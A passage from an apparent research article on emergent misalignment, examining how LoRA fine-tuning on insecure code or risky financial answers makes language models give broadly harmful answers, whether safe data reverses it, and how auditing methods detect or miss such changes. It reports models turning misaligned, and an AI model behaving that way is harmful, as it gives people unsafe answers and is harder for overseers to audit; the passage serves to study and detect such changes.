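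The rate on the usual eight questions was a fair measure of the total change, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but a poor measure of which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of adapters with the same rate on those questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 between repeated samples of test items for a single adapter. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the usual questions, even though Δ for discrimination was 0.18. A researcher who relied on those questions could therefore miss a change in one behaviour.

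Domingues and colleagues trained matched controls on the same prompts with harmless answers for 12 of the 13 datasets. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts themselves are unlikely to have caused the effect. The upvoted chemistry answers gave a different result, so the amount of misalignment from ordinary fine-tuning probably varies with the data and training settings.

In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters covered the MLPs in all 64 layers but attention in only 16. The other 48 layers have recurrent blocks instead of attention, and those blocks had no adapters. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited LoRA's effect and so explains the result. But MLP adapters can write a nearly constant vector without changing the recurrent blocks, and a constant vector is enough to produce some broad behaviours in other models. Differences in Qwen's earlier training may explain the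 result just as well. One could test this by adding a trained steering vector to the same model.

### Is a concentrated change easier to reverse?

Anyone who has the separate adapter can remove it, whatever its rank. It is harder to tell whether further training can undo the behaviour, though early experiments suggested that a small amount of good data could quickly reverse emergent misalignment.

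Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, using either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. In both cases, about 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment. With the rank-1 adapter, the model stayed aligned during the second round of risky training.

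The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They go further in their abstract, reporting that rapid realignment largely disappeared, although a figure caption describes realignment soon after the change. The safest conclusion is that answer length had made the model's recovery look more durable than it was. The rank-1 and rank-32 adapters behaved similarly in the original runs, so there is little sign that a more concentrated update is easier to reverse.

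Rao and colleagues also checked whether changes in the adapter's direction could predict changes in behaviour. If v_t is one of the adapter's vectors at training step t, they calculated

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

A value of −1 means the vector was moving in a straight line, and +1 means it had turned back. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the start of misalignment. In the new runs, a turn near step 200 did not coincide with a change in misalignment, and later rounds had many turns with no consistent relation to behaviour. This makes sense because an adapter can also change behaviour by writing more strongly in the same direction, which this measure would miss.

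The misaligned model gave more harmful answers to innocent questions, but Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. So a small set of directions can change a model's answers on many subjects without strongly affecting every safety behaviour. Similarly, the hesitation features changed the length of a reasoning model's answers more than their accuracy.

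Concentration is more useful for finding a change than for predicting behaviour. A repeated shift stands out against ordinary text, and rank truncation worked best on the AuditBench models with more concentrated updates. But looking for repeated shifts and truncating rank can both miss a behaviour that appears only in particular contexts or depends on weaker directions.

### Why doesn't a readable shift identify the MLP weights?

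The residual stream is a sum, so the shift at a given layer combines the changed outputs of every attention block and MLP layer up to that point. Many sets of weights can produce the same shift. For example, either a down-projection adapter in layer 5 or an O matrix adapter in layer 10 could add the direction for "cat". Even at the first token, where there is no earlier text, attention passes the token's own value through V and O, so the shift could come from an attention block or an MLP layer.

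A change in an MLP layer's output also need not come from a change in its weights. If x_base and x_tuned are the layer's inputs in the two models, the difference in its output is

[MLP_tuned(x_tuned) − MLP_base(x_tuned)] + [MLP_base(x_tuned) − MLP_base(x_base)]

The first part comes from the changed weights. The second part is the original layer's response to a changed input, and it can be large even in a layer without an adapter, as with Zuo and colleagues' attention-only adapters.

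Averaging over texts hides more of the mechanism. In the earlier three-neuron example, the gate adapter's average effect over texts A and B is (0.53, 1.06, 0). Neuron 3's average is 0 because its changes on the two texts cancel. Someone who saw only the average could not recover the separate changes or the single gate direction that caused them.

Comparing the shift with the weights can help, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that weight-based and activation-based methods can disagree about the same fine-tuned model. Measuring how much the change in each block's output contributes along δ is more direct. These contributions add up exactly to the length of δ, so they show which blocks write the shift. Removing the adapters one at a time would then help separate the blocks whose own weights cause the shift from those that only respond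 to changes in earlier layers.
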